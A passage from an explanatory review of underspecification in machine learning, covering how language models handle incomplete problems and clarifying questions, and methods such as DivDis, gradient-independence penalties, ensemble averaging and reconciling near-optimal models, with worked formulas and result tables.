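| School mathematics, in equations | 98% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| School mathematics, in words | 91% | 85% | 91% | 87% |
| Logic | 50% | 37% | 30% | 27% |
| Planning | 42% | 47% | 8% | 24% |

Part of the difference comes from the number of options. The mathematics problems averaged between three and four variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. But the logic problems were not inherently hard, since a simple program that searched backwards from the target for up to ten steps solved 99.8% of them.

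A model that could solve a problem could still fail to find what was missing from an incomplete version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, but chose a correct question for only 37% of the incomplete ones. This may be because solving a complete problem requires finding one chain of reasoning, while choosing a question requires checking that either answer would be enough to solve the problem.

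Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let models answer "not sure". In planning, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" in only 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. These tests ended in March 2025, so the models are now old.

Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of problems with several missing values tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On incomplete logic problems, models wrongly said that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. This figure does not measure how often they would ask for information they did not need. The models were poor at judging how many values were missing. When a problem lacked two, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

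The models found it even harder to choose which values to ask for. No model identified the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing values, or in more than 20% with three. Telling the models how many values were missing helped only modestly. They answered the logic problems correctly when given the missing values, so weak reasoning cannot explain these failures.

Models often recovered from a bad first question. Huang and colleagues compared conversations that began with a useful question with those in which only the second question was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by at most five percentage points between the two groups. Stopping too early did more harm. In medical problems, the order of the questions also mattered, because an early finding determines which examination makes sense next. Models that asked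 for every necessary fact but in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers.

An assistant can ask good questions and still give a poor answer. When different models read the same finished game of twenty questions, the stronger ones identified the object more often. An assistant can fail by not noticing that information is missing, asking about the wrong thing, stopping too soon or misusing the reply. A single score for the final answer does not show which of these failures occurred.

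### Alternatives that retraining does not find

The usual way to detect an underspecified model is to retrain it with new seeds and run the same stress test on every copy. This finds only alternatives that the pipeline produces reasonably often. If each run has a probability p of producing a given alternative, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and 50 runs, the chance is about 61%. If all the runs share an inductive bias that makes p practically zero, no realistic number of seeds will reveal the alternative.

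Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They kept only training pictures that showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so both the bird and the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handled worst. An ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Using a few labelled pictures to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither relied mainly on the bird.

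DivDis, the paper's own method, scored 82.4% with the same training labels. It searched for a second classifier that differed from the first and found one based on the bird.

### DivDis step by step

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the model. For the cow and camel classifier, the unlabelled photographs might include cows on sand and camels on grass.

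1. One network analyses each photograph and passes the result to several heads. A head is a final layer that makes its own prediction.
2. Training rewards every head for matching the labels on the training photographs.
3. On the unlabelled photographs, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about another's.
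4. An optional penalty keeps a head from giving nearly every unlabelled photograph the same label.
5. A person labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers becomes the final model.

The third step minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b. It is zero when the heads are independent. It is at its highest when they always agree, but also when they always disagree, since either head's answer then reveals the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head that simply reverses another's answers still relies on the same features.

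We can calculate when this leads to the right pair of heads. Let r be the share of unlabelled photographs in which the animal and the ground match as they did in training. One head sorts by animal and the other by background, so they agree on exactly that share. If both use each label half the time, then

I = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

| Animal and ground match in | Mutual information |
|---|---|
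| 0% of unlabelled photographs | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

At 50%, the two heads are independent, so the training objective favors them. At 75%, they are not independent, but they already disagree wherever the training labels allow, so no other pair could do better. At 25%, a head can do better than the animal rule by disagreeing with the background head on only half of the photographs. Out of 100 photographs, 75 combine the animal and the ground in a new way, and the second head should disagree on 50 of those. There are more than a billion billion ways to choose the 50, and inductive bias determines which 50 the head disagrees on. At 100%, the photographs contain no evidence that two rules exist.

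*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same dependence. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) In its experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck. DivDis worked best when digit and vehicle matched in half of the unlabelled images. D-BAT, a rival method that rewards outright disagreement, worked best when they never matched. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mixture wasn't the one that suited it best. A developer usually can't choose the mixture, and may not know it without labels.

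### What DivDis achieved

In 2022, DivDis was a clear advance on the problems it was built for. On the birds and a similar set of celebrity portraits, it did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, it detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. It did less well on the ordinary version of the portrait task, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. An established method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it with group labels.

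A few labels are enough because the difficult search for candidate heads is already done. When two heads disagree about a photograph with two possible labels, exactly one is right, so a correct label provides one bit of information about which to keep. Labelling photographs at random is less efficient, because those on which the heads agree don't help to choose between them. A person can sometimes choose without any new labels by looking at a map of the image regions that influenced each head. For example, in images that combined a digit with a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

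Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of Aligned AI, applied the same idea to the story of the camouflaged tanks. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it learned to tell them apart by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to find a second explanation for the labels. A person could choose the right explanation after seeing just the two pictures on which the explanations disagreed most. This avoids the problem with asking about borderline grey images. However, Leask and colleagues describe a single demonstration and give no accuracy figures.

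Searching for different classifiers doesn't remove the influence of inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining, instead of the best, lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make one architecture succeed while another did no better than chance, and then reverse the result. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. They assumed that the final step would always pick the best classifier found, so these failures came from the search, and more labels for that step would not have helped.

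### Classifiers that respond to different features

Teney and colleagues look for alternatives by comparing what affects each model's output. A model's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For two models with gradients v and w, training penalises

cos²(v, w) = (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w)),

which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. Suppose two numbers describe a photograph, one for the animal and one for the ground. A model that uses only the animal has a gradient like (1, 0), and one that uses only the ground has a gradient like (0, 1), so the penalty is 0. If the second model used both equally, with gradient (1, 1), the penalty would be 1/2.

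Real photographs have thousands of pixels, so they can change in thousands of perpendicular directions. Most of these directions are changes that never occur in photographs, such as a few unrelated pixels becoming brighter. Two models could satisfy the penalty by responding differently to such changes and still classify every real picture identically. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which natural pictures vary, and add a second penalty on the part of each gradient that lies outside them.

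This second penalty helped greatly on the collages of a handwritten digit, another digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, where ordinary networks had learned only the handwritten digit. With the first penalty alone, Teney and colleagues had to train far more than 32 models before any used another picture. With both penalties, four models were enough to cover all four pictures. The method produces candidate models but doesn't choose among them, and these results assume that someone can pick the best one for each test. The researchers also combined the most useful features from several models into a single new one, but they used labels from the new setting to choose those models.

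The constraint applies at the training images, so it doesn't require the cues to disagree in a particular proportion of the unlabelled data. However, models with different gradients respond differently to small changes in an image but may still give the same answers on the photographs that matter. Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of an earlier gradient-based method from Teney's group, with two models, and reported a score of only 33.4% on the birds. Teney and colleagues expected methods that learn only two models to do badly on the collages, which contain four cues. Neither comparison shows which approach is better in general.

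### Making good models agree

Equally accurate models sometimes give the same person different answers, as the 78 models of reoffending in Catalonia did. When this is the problem, developers want to reduce the differences between the models, but DivDis and the gradient penalty increase them.

The simplest remedy is to average the models' predictions. Suppose that models from one pipeline give an applicant an average probability of 0.55 of repaying a loan, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the lender approves anyone above 0.5. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the models would reject this applicant. Averaging M independent models divides the standard deviation by √M, so an average of 10 models would reject the applicant about 6% of the time, and an average of 25 less than 1%. An applicant whose average is exactly 0.5 would get an arbitrary answer however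 many models the lender used.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, studied how to decide which predictions a human expert should check. Their score combines how far an ensemble's average is from the threshold with how much each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Compared with scoring a single model by its local variability, using an ensemble let far fewer wrong predictions pass unchecked and sent only moderately more cases to experts. But they note that two small ensembles from the same pipeline can disagree, and that models can agree and all be wrong.

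Averaging leaves the individual models as they were. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead correct the models themselves. They start with 25 good models and repeatedly pick the pair that disagrees most on held-out data. They collect the cases in which one of the two gives a noticeably higher probability, and use the correct labels to see which model does worse on them. That model's predictions for those cases then shift by

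z = λ(y − f) + (1 − λ)(g − f),

where y is the actual rate of positive outcomes among the cases, f is the model's average prediction, g is the average prediction of all 25 models, and λ sets how much the outcomes count relative to the consensus.

For example, suppose model A predicts a 70% chance of repayment for every applicant in a group and model B predicts 40%, while half of the group actually repaid. A is further from the actual rate, so its predictions are the ones corrected. If the consensus is 55% and λ is 1/2, they change by 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.175, to 52.5%. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 12.5. The method keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's error, and applies it to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

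| Prediction task | Change in the rate of disagreement | Change in accuracy compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| High income | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| Reoffending | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% |
| Travel time to work | −96.1% | +2.6% |

Here two models disagree about a case if their probabilities differ by more than 0.05. The table shows relative changes, averaged over ten random divisions of the data. The reductions are large, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, agreement within one set of 25 models does not guarantee that another team's set would give the same answers.

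The procedure also does not correct mistakes that all the models share, since it acts only where models disagree. To correct those, Haghighat and colleagues compare each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar people in the held-out data. This brought predictions closer to local outcomes, but used alone, it lowered accuracy by 0.5% to 4.2%. They suspect the drop came from comparing too few people at a time.

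Reconciliation would not help with the cow and camel classifiers, because the animal rule and the background rule give the same label to every held-out photograph. The procedure would find no disagreements to correct, and the two classifiers would still label cows in the desert differently.

### When one remedy affects both

Labeling a photograph of a cow in the desert both settles a question about the task and rules out models. Two of the four simple rules that fit the original photographs also fit this label, and adding a label for a camel on grass leaves only one. Each label halves the number of remaining rules, as a good clarifying question would.

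The label affects the trained model only if the pipeline uses it well. Adding one photograph to a million others raises the background rule's error rate to only one in a million, so the rule stays in the near-optimal set for any ordinary tolerance. DivDis instead trains the candidates first and then uses the label to choose between them, so a single label can determine which one is selected.

Averaging has much less effect on an open task. If half the models sort by animal and half by background, their average prediction for a cow on sand is about 50% "cow". The developer can tell from this that there is a problem, but not which rule the person wanted. If all the models share a bias towards the background, the average is a confident prediction of "camel". Averaging a thousand models from the same pipeline would make that prediction very stable but would not correct it.

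Clarifying a request can make the task better specified, but it does not fix an underspecified model. It cannot change a training pipeline that receives only pictures and labels, so separately trained models may still differ. Two separately trained language models can still give different answers to a perfectly clear prompt. Prompt optimizers can improve how well one model follows a list of requirements, but only after someone has written the list.

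To affect training, developers have to turn the clarification into labels, a test or a constraint. One example is the penalty that kept bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects, which worked because the researchers had already decided they wanted the narrow behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues likewise called for flexible ways to steer pipelines towards inductive biases that suit each application, but someone who knows the application has to specify those biases.

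The methods in the table find or reduce disagreements between models, but a disagreement alone does not show which kind of underspecification is present. Someone still has to judge whether the answer should come from the person or from a measurement.

| Method | What it detects | What it repairs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions chosen by information gain | Differences between candidate solutions | An open task, if the user can answer | Readings absent from the candidates; differences between trained models |
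| Retraining with new seeds and a stress test | Variation that the pipeline readily produces | Nothing directly, though it allows a choice between the runs | Alternatives that a shared inductive bias suppresses; which task the person meant |
| DivDis | Rules that fit the training labels but differ on unlabelled data | The choice of model, and of task if a label shows what the person wants | Rules that the unlabelled data or the network's bias hide |
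| Gradient independence | Models that respond to different features | Nothing until someone selects or combines the models | Which features ought to count |
| Averaging | Cases in which the models are divided | Much of the arbitrary variation in answers | Shared errors; which task the person meant |
| Reconciling near-optimal models | Groups of cases on which good models disagree | Disagreement that held-out labels can judge | Shared errors; disagreements that appear only on unfamiliar data |
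| Labels for disputed cases | Which candidates fit the person's answer | Both kinds, if the pipeline gives the labels enough weight | Disputes that no candidate has revealed |
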